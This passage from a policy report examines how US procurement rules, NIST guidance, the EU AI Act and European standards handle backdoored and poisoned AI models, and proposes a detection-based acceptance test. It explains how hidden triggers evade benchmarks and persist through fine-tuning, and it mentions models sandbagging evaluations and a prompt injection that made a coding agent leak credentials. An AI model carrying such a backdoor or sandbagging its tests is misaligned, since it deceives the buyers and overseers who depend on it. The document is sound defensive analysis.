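The change in the first row excludes most of the model types that TrojAI tested. For example, the final clause doesn't apply to a network that finds road signs in photographs, even if an agency buys it for a vehicle, because the network is not a language model.

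The clause also doesn't apply when a contractor uses a language model only internally and the government neither receives nor uses the model. This exception could matter for backdoors that make a model write insecure code. If a contractor used such a model to write software for an agency, the agency would receive the insecure code but not the model, so the clause probably wouldn't apply unless the contracting officer decided otherwise.

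The March draft doesn't mention backdoors, poisoning or tampering with a model. The safeguards it requires against "unauthorized alteration, or corruption" apply to government data. Two accounts of the final clause, Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), describe no duty to test for backdoors. The draft and the final clause mainly protect the information that agencies enter into a model.

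### Duties that follow the data

Will reports that during the consultation, Nvidia's head of external affairs told GSA, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The final clause largely works this way, because a contractor has to pass duties on to a subcontractor only if the subcontractor handles government data.

That makes sense for confidentiality, since a company that never receives the data can't leak it, but a company can plant a backdoor without receiving the data. Suppose one company trains a model, a second hosts it and a third builds it into a product for an agency. The second and third handle government data and have duties under the clause. The first had the best opportunity to plant a backdoor, but the others don't have to pass any duties on to it because it never sees the data.

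The company that sells the product remains responsible to the government and must use its best efforts to vet its subcontractors. According to Legal 500, it can show that it has done so with the subcontractors' own attestations and existing audit or certification documents. The vetting is about whether subcontractors can handle government data safely. A signed statement is weak evidence about a backdoor anyway, because a supplier would sign whether it had planted one or had unknowingly trained on poisoned documents.

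The clause defines a fully open model as one whose architecture, weights, code and datasets are all public. Contractors don't have to pass on the requirements about origin and foreign control for fully open models or other open-source components. This exception doesn't cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but not the training data and code. PSC, a trade association of government contractors, had told GSA that the duties in the June draft were unworkable for developers of open-weight models (PSC, 2026).

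Only a fully open model lets outsiders search the training data for poison, which is a technical argument for treating the two differently. But a few hundred poisoned documents are hard to find in a huge training set, and a contractor who relies on the exception doesn't have to show that anyone searched the data.

Closed American models satisfy the preference for domestic systems but are the hardest for an agency to examine, because it can usually reach them only through the supplier's interface. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run weight analysis or trigger inversion on it. The models the clause disfavors are therefore often the ones an agency could test best.

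### When the model changes

A test result applies only to the weights the tester examined, so an agency needs to know when a supplier replaces them. The clause's notice periods are its most useful part here. According to Legal 500, the clause requires 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as adding or replacing a language model. If a provider withdraws a model, the contractor has five business days after hearing from the provider to tell the agency.

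The March draft would also have required contractors to make a reasonable effort to give the agency access to both the old and new versions for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. An agency could have used that time to test both versions with the same triggers, and 30 days should be enough to repeat most of the tests described so far.

The rules are less clear when a supplier keeps the same model and trains it a little more. The seven-day notice applies to a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the model less accurate or useful. A new backdoor needn't have any of these effects while its trigger is absent. A supplier could easily consider a drop in accuracy immaterial if it were as small as the one in Gu and colleagues' road-sign network. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken an existing backdoor or, as the replication of Sleeper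 Agents found, let one return after it seemed to be gone.

A contractor that found a working backdoor would probably have to report it. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the reporting duty covers incidents that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data, which includes the model's outputs. A trigger that makes the model give false answers or send out files should meet that definition. The contractor has 72 hours to report the incident and must send daily updates until it resolves the problem.

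However, this deadline starts when the contractor discovers the incident or, for a material violation of the clause, when the contractor has actual knowledge of the violation. Neither rule requires contractors to look for backdoors, so those that don't look are unlikely to have anything to report.

When a contract ends, the contractor must delete government data and anything it developed specially for the government, including fine-tuned weights, unless the contracting officer instructs otherwise in writing. If someone discovered a backdoor trigger a year later, investigators would need those weights to find out whether the agency's version responded to it. An agency worried about backdoors should therefore keep a copy or order the contractor to keep one.

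### The government's right to run tests

GSA doesn't require contractors to test for backdoors, but an agency can run its own tests. The final clause, as Will quotes it, lets the government conduct automated assessments of a language model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". The last item is broad enough to include backdoors. The clause also overrides conflicting commercial terms, so a supplier presumably can't use its terms of service to prevent such a test.

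The March draft described these assessments in more detail. The contractor had to provide tools and interfaces so that the government could run its benchmarks automatically on the system in use. The government could keep the benchmarks secret, which would have stopped suppliers from adjusting their models to the questions beforehand. TrojAI's sequestered tests have the same advantage.

An automated benchmark sends prompts to the model and scores the answers, but a prompt activates a backdoor only if it contains the trigger. Suppose an agency runs 10,000 prompts of 300 tokens each. These contain about 3 million three-token sequences, out of about 33 trillion possible with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If an attacker chose a three-token trigger at random, the chance that it appears in the benchmark would be about one in 11 million.

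An agency could improve its tests by guessing which triggers an attacker would choose, such as a future year, the name of a government department or a phrase that occurs only in official documents. This would help against a careless attacker. The tests would still leave out any trigger that nobody thought of, so a good score would mean only that the model behaved normally on the benchmark's prompts.

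Test methods that don't depend on guessing mostly need the model's weights. The March draft gave the government access to the system through "agreed-upon methods", so the government would have had to negotiate access to the weights. Under the final clause, the contractor still owns the underlying model, while the government owns custom work such as fine-tuning for a particular agency. It isn't clear whether an agency could use that ownership to demand the complete fine-tuned model for a scan. The safest course would be for the agency to write access to the weights into the order before awarding it.

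Suppliers may also object to secret tests. BSA, a software trade association, asked GSA to use widely available evaluation methods for its rules on political bias "in lieu of undisclosed, bespoke government standards". Publishing a test lets suppliers check it for mistakes, but it also lets dishonest suppliers prepare for it. TrojAI addressed this by publishing example models and the scoring rules while hiding the test models. An agency could similarly publish its method and false positive rate but keep the prompts secret.

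The only testing evidence that the clause clearly requires from contractors concerns the "unbiased AI principles" from an executive order, not backdoors. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must still provide documents and testing methods tied to those principles on request. GSA removed the list of principles from the final text after complaints that they were unworkable. The same objection would apply to a vague demand for a model with no backdoors, so a backdoor requirement would need to specify the test.

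The suspension rule is better suited to backdoors than the rules on documents are. Under the June draft, a suspension lasted until the contractor had dealt with "performance issues", but a backdoored model performs well on ordinary work. The final clause allows the government to suspend use at any time. An agency could therefore stop using a model after a suspicious scan result and investigate, without first proving that it contains a backdoor.

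Terminating the contract for cause is a bigger step, and a detector's probability score alone might not justify it. A trigger that anyone can type in would be strong evidence. If the government terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order. That may be far less than the damage from a backdoor that has leaked files for months.

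The clause could also help an agency notice a backdoor while the system is running. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that systems which reason, retrieve documents or take actions in several steps must provide an audit trail and a summary of the steps they record. If a hidden comment made a coding agent send login credentials to an outsider, as in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the transfer might appear in that record, but only after the credentials had been sent. The requirement doesn't cover the model's internal reasoning, so the record might not show what triggered the backdoor.

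### Origin and disclosure in place of a test

GSA relies mostly on knowing who made a model and what the supplier discloses about it. Origin matters because a foreign government may be able to force a developer to alter a model, and American courts have more power over American companies. A rule that excludes a hostile supplier also keeps out all of that supplier's backdoors, whatever triggers them, including those no scanner could find. Contracting officers can apply such a rule without technical training.

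An attacker doesn't have to be the supplier. Developers in every country may train on the same poisoned public dataset. An American company can also have a malicious employee or build on a component that someone else altered. The ban in the March draft would have kept out foreign components, but not poisoned text that an American developer had collected from the web. It would also have excluded many harmless foreign models.

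Mondaq reports that the ban on foreign components drew heavy criticism from industry. The final clause instead directs contractors to maximise their use of systems that are developed, managed and operated in the United States and protected against control by foreign governments. Because this is a preference, contractors can still supply foreign models, and GSA doesn't require stricter technical tests for them.

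The disclosure rule is more relevant to backdoors because it concerns changes to the model itself. After due diligence, a contractor has to disclose whether anyone modified or configured the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. BSA wanted GSA to drop an earlier version of the rule. Failing that, it wanted to limit disclosure to changes that a foreign government had requested and that made the system materially different from the standard commercial version.

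BSA had a point about false alarms. A developer that adjusts a model to comply with a foreign privacy law would have to disclose the change, even though the change has nothing to do with tampering. If many suppliers make such disclosures, contracting officers may start to ignore them. A developer that had planted a backdoor for a foreign government would have a strong reason to hide it, and the contractor selling the product might never find out. The rule also does not cover backdoors that criminals or employees plant for their own purposes.

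If investigators find a backdoor and can show that the contractor knew about it, the contractor's false disclosure should make it easier for the government to end the contract. That threat may deter some suppliers, but its credibility depends on how well the available tests can detect backdoors.

A model's origin and its supplier's disclosures are therefore most useful for deciding which models to test and how thoroughly. A modification that a foreign government requested would be a good reason to demand the weights, compare them with the standard release and search the differences. Used instead of testing, the two rules give the government little protection except from suppliers who are honest about a known risk.

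### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The government can also test models without a contract. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI the job of examining foreign AI systems for security problems, including possible backdoors. The plan doesn't require developers to submit their models, but CAISI can download open-weight models like anyone else.

CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that CAISI used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The main finding in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* is that the DeepSeek models lagged behind in performance, cost, security and adoption.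 The announcement also warns that security shortcomings and censorship may pose risks to developers, consumers and national security.

None of these headline findings is about a backdoor. A model can be insecure because it is easy to jailbreak, as Mistral 7B was even without a backdoor. A poor security score is a good reason not to use a model for sensitive work, but it doesn't show that the developer tampered with the model, and a good score wouldn't rule out a backdoor.

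Censorship is a closer parallel to a backdoor, since a developer can train a model to change its answers whenever a certain topic comes up. A topic can also serve as a backdoor trigger, as in the VPI attack. But testers can guess which subjects a Chinese developer might censor and ask about them, while they don't know what to ask to set off a backdoor. CAISI's ability to measure censorship therefore doesn't show that it could find a hidden trigger in the same model.

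South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) reports that the evaluation described Chinese models as "adversary AI". The headline results don't support a claim that CAISI found deliberate sabotage, although the phrase may suggest it did.

A proper backdoor test of these models would be hard. DeepSeek publishes the weights, so CAISI could use methods that need them. But R1 and V3.1 have hundreds of billions of parameters, far more than any model in the TrojAI or Haystack tests. CAISI would also lack a clean version for comparison, since the released model is the original. To interpret a negative result, CAISI would first have to plant backdoors in copies of a model this size and measure how many its method found.

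Even a successful test would cover only the versions that CAISI examined. Other companies fine-tune and redistribute DeepSeek's models, and a buyer of one of these copies would need to test it. CAISI's published evaluation is still useful to an agency choosing a model, but it doesn't bar anyone from using DeepSeek.

Executive Order 14409 also creates a government testing process. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes classified benchmarks of "advanced cyber capabilities", but these measure what a model can do, not whether someone has tampered with it.

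### NIST's guidance

Contract writers can make NIST's guidance binding by referring to it. GSA's final clause uses NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to define which kinds of subcontractor work the clause covers. Under Section 1513, the Pentagon must draw on NIST's SP 800 series where feasible. That series includes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, and NIST has been developing overlays that adapt the catalogue to AI systems.

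Many controls in the catalogue are practices, such as restricting who can change a system or recording where its components came from. These can make a backdoor harder to plant and easier to trace. An organisation can follow them all without learning whether a particular model contains a backdoor, so a contract that refers to the catalogue would still need to specify a test.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, covers backdoors in far more detail than either purchasing rule. It describes methods for finding poisoned data and examining finished models, but it is a reference work and has no pass mark. A pass mark would be hard to set because telling a backdoor from a natural feature of the data requires assumptions about the attack.

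No supplier, therefore, could meet a contract that required proof that a model has no backdoor. A contract could reasonably require a detection rate and a false positive rate for stated types of trigger, measured on models similar in size and design to the one on sale. The supplier would then have to repeat the test whenever the weights changed.

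## The EU AI Act and the European and British security standards

The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to look for poisoned models, which published accounts of GSA's contract clause do not mention. The duty is in Article 15, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. These are systems that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights, such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency.

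The Act leaves the technical detail to standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting one on AI cybersecurity for this purpose. A third body, ETSI, has published a more general security standard based on a voluntary British code.

### The wording of Article 15

The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system (or has it developed) and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Paragraph 5, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, calls for measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack. These include data poisoning, which manipulates the training data, and model poisoning, which manipulates "pre-trained components used in training". Attackers can use either to plant a backdoor, but the article doesn't mention backdoors or triggers.

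Providers need these measures only "where appropriate", and their technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. The law firm Lewis Silkin sees some element of proportionality in this. A company that trains a small classifier from scratch on its own records has no pre-trained component to check, but one that downloads a model to rank patients would find it much harder to argue that a check for model poisoning is inappropriate. The article doesn't specify how thorough the check must be.

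The phrase about pre-trained components fits a provider that fine-tunes someone else's model, but it fits less well if the provider uses the model unchanged and so does no training. Even then, a backdoor might count as one of the "model flaws" that paragraph 5 also lists.

Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. An outsider who poisons public data clearly qualifies. A developer who plants a backdoor in a model before selling it to the provider is a less clear case, because the provider authorised the developer to train the model but not to tamper with it. A provider that plants a backdoor in its own system isn't a third party.

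A provider could also try to comply without examining the finished model. It could look for poisoning by searching the training data for suspicious records or by comparing a downloaded file with the original, but neither check would reveal a backdoor already in the original.

Article 15 has few provisions on measurement. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use. A provider could have met that requirement honestly with Gu and colleagues' backdoored road-sign network. The Commission must also encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". Those metrics could include backdoor detection, although the paragraph doesn't mention cybersecurity.

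Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, which is its closest requirement to one on backdoor persistence. A backdoor that returned after an update would arguably breach this rule, but the provider doesn't have to measure the attack success rate before and after the update. The article's rule for systems that keep learning after sale covers biased outputs that influence later inputs, not persistence.

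### Who checks, and from when

Under the 2024 text of the Act, providers themselves assess most high-risk systems that have a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, credit scoring or emergency triage. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's own assessment, which often also involves a notified body.

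A notified body can run its own tests and, if other evidence is insufficient, request access to the trained model and its parameters, which would make weight analysis and trigger inversion possible. In a self-assessment, nobody outside the company has to examine the weights before the system goes on sale.

These duties don't apply yet. The Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

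A provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but for systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial. A provider could probably avoid new assessments by describing regular retraining in its original documents, even though retraining can weaken a backdoor or let one return.

### How a harmonised standard works

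An assessor can't easily check whether a provider has taken "appropriate" measures to detect model poisoning. A harmonised standard is meant to make such duties more specific. The Commission requests the standard, and the standards bodies write it and consult their national members. If the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that chooses another approach has to justify it.

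For example, a standard could require providers to scan every downloaded model with a detector that, in a test on similar models, had caught at least 80% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged at most 5% of clean ones. An assessor could compare the provider's report with those figures. If the standard required only "suitable checks", a provider might comply by confirming that it had downloaded the right file, and would get the same presumption of conformity.

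### The draft standard on AI cybersecurity

The draft standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It is intended mainly for organisations in any sector that put high-risk systems on the market, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN.

National bodies received the draft for comment on 7 May 2026, and DIN lists 15 July as the end of the German comment period. The catalogue entry for the CEN and CENELEC draft gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date and lists the draft as "not harmonised", so following it doesn't yet give a provider the presumption of conformity.

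The first edition of prEN 18282 may not change much in response to comments. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) described a temporary measure to speed up their AI standards. If the consultation on a draft is positive, they can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this with prEN 18282, a request for a better backdoor test would have to wait for that version.

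The standards bodies sell the full draft, but a free sample includes the contents list, the scope and some of the definitions. The contents list has separate headings for data poisoning and model poisoning, each divided into prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. The headings under testing include "poisoning resistance testing" and "acceptance criteria". The sample doesn't show whether these clauses name a test, metric or threshold for backdoors.

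The draft is unlikely to contain a detailed test, though. The heading for poisoning resistance testing shares a page with the headings before and after it, so the clause is too short for a protocol like TrojAI's. The draft also has no normative references, so it doesn't make any outside document compulsory. The definitions are in nearly alphabetical order and go from "availability" to "circumstances" without an entry for "backdoor".

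The scope calls for "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, but the definition of detection is loose. It allows detection to rely on monitoring or on departures from expected operation, and to take place while the system is in use. A provider could therefore count a measure as detection even if it works only after somebody has used the trigger.

The draft also allows alternative measures when a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. This exception makes sense because no detector works on every kind of model, but a provider could use it to explain why it didn't scan for backdoors.

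Another heading under testing is "life cycle triggers". These are presumably events after which a provider has to test again, not backdoor triggers. If fine-tuning is one of them and the repeated test looks for backdoors, the standard would address persistence more directly than Article 15 does.

### The largest general-purpose models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and document the results. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the Commission's AI Office can enforce the rules for new general-purpose models from 2026 and for existing ones from 2027.

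The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool. The code doesn't mention backdoors or hidden triggers in its commitments on safety measures, security and reporting, or in its rules for evaluating models.

Adversarial testing under the code mainly checks whether someone can get around a model's safeguards, for example with jailbreaks or fine-tuning attacks. The specified risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, and a backdoor could contribute to any of them. But testers who look for jailbreaks are likely to find those rather than backdoors, as happened when Hughes and colleagues tried gradient-based searches.

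Developers must also try to prevent a model from deceiving its evaluators, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test. Backdoors pose a similar problem, except that a backdoored model doesn't have to recognise a test to behave normally during it.

The code's rules on access are more useful. Evaluators must have adequate access to the model, including activations, gradients and relevant training data where appropriate. The code lists at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Developers normally have to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own. Access to gradients, which US contract rules don't guarantee an agency, would let those evaluators try trigger inversion, but the code doesn't require them to.

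The developer sends the results to the AI Office in a Model Report, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five random samples are very unlikely to include a rare trigger. If further training materially changes the model's capabilities or tendencies in a way that undermines the original safety case, the developer must update the report before releasing the changed version. A backdoor that returns without the developer noticing wouldn't prompt an update.

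The security measures are mostly meant to prevent theft and unauthorised access. They include encrypting the weights, limiting who can access them and keeping a register of every copy, which also makes tampering harder. The code also covers insider threats, including sabotage by AI models. These security duties end once the developer publishes the weights. Published weights no longer need protection from theft, but publication also makes it easier for attackers to distribute altered copies.

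If a backdoor caused a serious incident, the developer would have to investigate and report the inputs that led to the harmful output. This might reveal the trigger, but only after the harm had occurred.

### The UK code and ETSI's standard

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) in January 2025, intending it as the basis for a global standard. ETSI published its version, TS 104 223, three months later. According to ETSI's announcement (2025), the specification has 13 principles, which expand to 72 trackable principles. ETSI then turned the specification into a European standard, EN 304 223, which it adopted on 8 December 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* notes that the standard also builds on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

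The British code and the ETSI standard have nearly identical provisions on supply chains, data and testing. The table gives the main ones from the ETSI standard, EN 304 223 (*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, 2025). "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

| Provision | Strength | Value against backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Justify using a poorly documented model, assess its risks and add controls | Shall | Leaves a record of why the company trusted the model |
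| Repeat evaluations on a released model before using it | Shall | Helps only if the evaluations look for backdoors |
| Publish cryptographic hashes of model components | Shall | Reveals altered copies |
| Document where public training data came from and how the developer uses it | Shall | Helps trace poisoned data |
| Record the web address and the date of collection | Should | Shows whether a reported attack is in the data |
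| Test every model as part of a security assessment before release | Shall | Depends on the test |
| Use independent security testers | Should | Makes it harder to hide a bad result |
| Test again after a major update | Should | Could reveal a backdoor that has returned |

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. A user who compared hashes would have noticed that the PoisonGPT model wasn't the original.

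Both documents say that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". The provenance records are therefore meant for investigating attacks that someone reports later. The date of collection can be important. If an attacker bought an expired web domain in March, pages collected from it in January would be safe from that attack, but pages collected in May might not be.

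ETSI also recommends monitoring a model's internal states where this could help address security threats. Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents are one way to do this.

EN 304 223 doesn't mention backdoors, although ETSI's earlier *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) has a section on mitigating backdoor attacks. The standard's references include the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy but not the ETSI report.

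A companion document, TS 104 216, provides guidance on assessing whether an AI system conforms to EN 304 223. EN 304 223 lists this document as potentially useful but not as required for conformance. The standard sets no detection rate or false positive rate for an assessor to check, so two companies could claim to have tested for the same risk with very different methods.

Neither document is legally binding by itself. In the British code, "shall" indicates a requirement only for those who choose to follow the code. The code probably doesn't cover businesses that sell models but don't develop or deploy them, so a reseller could pass on a backdoored model without being expected to check it.

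EN 304 223 has a more formal status, since national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies still don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires it. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation for the standard. Following EN 304 223 may help a company organise its evidence for Article 15, but it doesn't provide the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

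### A hospital triage system

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight language model, fine-tunes it on hospital records and sells it in the EU and the UK. The system reads nurses' notes to rank emergency patients by urgency. The company doesn't know that the original model has a backdoor that makes it assign the lowest urgency whenever a note contains a certain phrase.

| Instrument | Does it bind the company? | Evidence relevant to backdoors |
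|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Yes, once the high-risk duties apply | Technical documentation on the downloaded model, training data, cybersecurity measures and tests |
| prEN 18282 | No, but it could later give a presumption of conformity | Records of vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests; reasons for any alternative measures |
| Article 55 and the EU code | Normally not, since the duties fall on the original developer of a systemic-risk model | None from the triage company |
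| UK code | No | Risk assessment of the downloaded model, repeated evaluations, data sources and a security test |
| EN 304 223 | Only if a law or contract requires it | Much the same as for the UK code, with a new test recommended after major updates |

The company would mostly keep these records itself and show them to authorities on request, but a notified body would examine them before the system went on sale. The Act lists emergency triage as a sensitive use, and the duties for such uses start in December 2027. If the software also counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, the rules for regulated products may apply instead, starting in August 2028.

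The company probably won't have the original developer's full evidence. Even if the model is large enough for Article 55, the developer sends the full Model Report to the AI Office and has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to deal with systemic risks. A smaller open-weight model may have no such report.

The company's file could look complete and still contain almost no evidence about the backdoor. It might include a matching hash, a list of data sources, an accuracy score, a jailbreak test and a monitoring plan. The hash would match because the backdoor was already in the original. If the phrase appeared in 20 of 100,000 patient notes and the system got all 20 wrong, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.02 percentage points, which routine monitoring would probably miss.

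Better evidence would include backdoor scans of the downloaded model before and after fine-tuning, along with the scanner's detection and false positive rates on similar models. Article 15 could justify demanding this evidence in such a high-stakes use, but it doesn't clearly require it, and neither does the UK code or EN 304 223.

### Should the rules name a method?

The rules let companies choose the method, with good reason. If a law had named the best detector of 2020, when TrojAI was testing image classifiers, hospitals would now have to run a scan that doesn't suit their language models. European rules also take years to change, and even comments on a draft standard may have to wait for a second edition.

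A compulsory detector would also give attackers a fixed target, like the detectors that entrants evaded in the Trojan Detection Challenge. A company that trains a small model on its own verified data may get little benefit from an expensive scan.

The main objection to an open-ended requirement is that companies can meet it with very weak evidence. A careful provider may spend weeks on trigger inversion, while a competitor checks a hash and writes a paragraph about monitoring. Both can claim to have taken appropriate measures, and the competitor has lower costs. An assessor who suspects that the competitor did too little has no required figure to cite. The word "appropriate" also needs clarifying. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes "conceptual tests" for deciding what counts as appropriate and state-of-the-art risk mitigation.

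The arguments against naming a detector apply less to naming the results a company must report. Detectors have changed much since 2020, but the detection rate and false positive rate are still meaningful for all of them. A standard could require both figures and let companies choose the detector. Companies with a good reason not to scan could explain it, as the draft standard already allows. CEN and CENELEC could put these requirements in prEN 18282's clause on acceptance criteria and update the minimum figures as detectors improve.

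## What an acceptance test could show a buyer or regulator

If a standard required companies to report a detection rate and a false positive rate, someone would have to measure both on models like the one for sale. A buyer could base an acceptance test on those measurements, which a delivered model would have to pass before anyone used it. None of the programmes and rules described so far includes a complete test of this kind, but several have tried parts of it.

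### A possible test

For the hospital triage system, the test could go like this:

1. The buyer states the threat: who might have planted a backdoor, what harm it would do, which kinds of trigger matter and how often a trigger has to work. For triage, the harm might be a falsely low urgency rating after a fixed phrase, with an ASR of at least 30%.
2. The buyer obtains the weights of the delivered model and, if possible, a clean reference model, such as the public release that the supplier started from.
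3. An independent body trains models of the same size and design on similar work and plants backdoors in some of them. It hides these models from the supplier and from the detector's developers.
4. The body fixes the false positive rate in advance, for example at 5%. It sets the detector's threshold on one group of clean models, then measures the detection rate and false positive rate on the rest without moving the threshold.
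5. The body runs the detector on the delivered model.
6. If the detector flags the model, investigators look for a trigger or an innocent explanation.
7. The supplier reports every change to the weights, and the body runs the detector again. A new base model also requires new test models.

### What existing programmes have tried

The best-supported part of an acceptance test is building hidden models and running detectors on them. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's October 2024 detection round had 136 hidden language models, and Hughes and colleagues made about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. A test set of a few hundred models is therefore realistic at these sizes, but neither project included models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

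In August 2025, NIST released the test models from its April 2024 language-model round. A testing body would likewise have to replace its hidden models, perhaps every year or two. It would also have to vary how it trains them, because Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate.

Getting a clean reference model is harder. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) notes that people who download a model typically can't compare it with the original weights. For the April 2024 round, NIST referred contractors to Hugging Face, a public repository, for examples of clean models. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a buyer can't assume that a public release is clean. A tester with no reference model could train several "student" models to imitate the delivered one and test statistically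 whether it differs from them. Reese and colleagues count this among their most successful methods for working with little data.

Only small trials have tested a threshold fixed in advance. TrojAI had the separate training, test and holdout sets that such a trial requires, but its main score, ROC-AUC, doesn't use a threshold. Microsoft's Haystack scanner did use a preset threshold, but the researchers checked it on only 13 clean models.

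Investigating flagged models is still mostly a proposal, since *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found no method that reliably recovers the backdoor from a flagged model. Investigators could at least run a second detector. TrojAI's test teams got better results by combining detectors from different contractors than by combining detectors from the same contractor, although the gains were less reliable on the holdout models.

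Routine retesting is also untried, and it would produce false alarms. If a supplier updates a clean model every month and each version's test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. The real figure is probably lower, because a detector that passes one version will often pass the next.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a government receives 1,000 models, 10 of which have a backdoor. Its detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It would flag 9 of the backdoored models and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so only 9 of about 59 flags would be correct.

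The table compares this with a market in which one model in 10,000 has a backdoor. The figures are averages.

| | 10 backdoored in 1,000 | 1 backdoored in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | 9 | 0.9 |
| Clean models flagged | 49.5 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 0.2% |
| Backdoored models among those that pass | 1 in 940 | 1 in 95,000 |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns. A flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.90/0.05, or 18, and a pass multiplies them by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.1. If the odds were 1 to 99 before the test, a flag raises them to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. If they were 1 to 9,999, a flag raises them to 18 to 9,999, a probability of only about 0.2%.

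Nobody knows what share of models are backdoored. TrojAI found no confirmed cases in public repositories, so the share may be below one in 10,000 across the whole market, though it may be far higher among models from anonymous accounts that copy a well-known developer's name. If a buyer tests the riskiest deliveries first, a flag is more likely to indicate a real backdoor.

A second detector with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Run on the 58 flagged models, it would flag about 8 of the backdoored ones again but only 2 or 3 of the clean ones, so about three quarters of the remaining flags would be correct. If only one model in 10,000 were backdoored, 3% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, the second detector would probably help less, since both might react to the same natural trojans.

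If one model in 10,000 is backdoored, a detector's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half its flags to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets that rate, a tester would need to run it on about 33,000 clean models without a false alarm. TrojAI's published datasets contain 19,264 models, including both clean and backdoored ones. When backdoors are this rare, a flag can justify an investigation but is hardly ever enough to accuse a supplier.

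### How many test models are enough

The 90% and 5% in these examples are assumptions, and a small test can't establish them. If a detector misses a share m of backdoored models, the chance that it catches all of n test models is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector catches all six backdoored models in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 39%. A detector that misses 39% of backdoors would still catch all six about one time in twenty.

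| Backdoored test models, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

TrojAI's first round on large language models, in which four detectors had perfect scores, was about this small. NIST's documentation page for the round, *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, lists 12 hidden test models and describes half the models as poisoned. That suggests six of the test models had backdoors, but the page doesn't give a separate count for the test set. If "half" also covers the two training models, both of which were backdoored, only five of the test models had backdoors, and the bound would be 45%.

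The perfect scores do show that the detectors were responding to a real difference between the backdoored and clean models. A detector that ranked the six backdoored and six clean models at random would place every backdoored model above every clean one only once in 924 tries, on average. But the round didn't test a threshold set beforehand, and even the 39% bound would require such a test.

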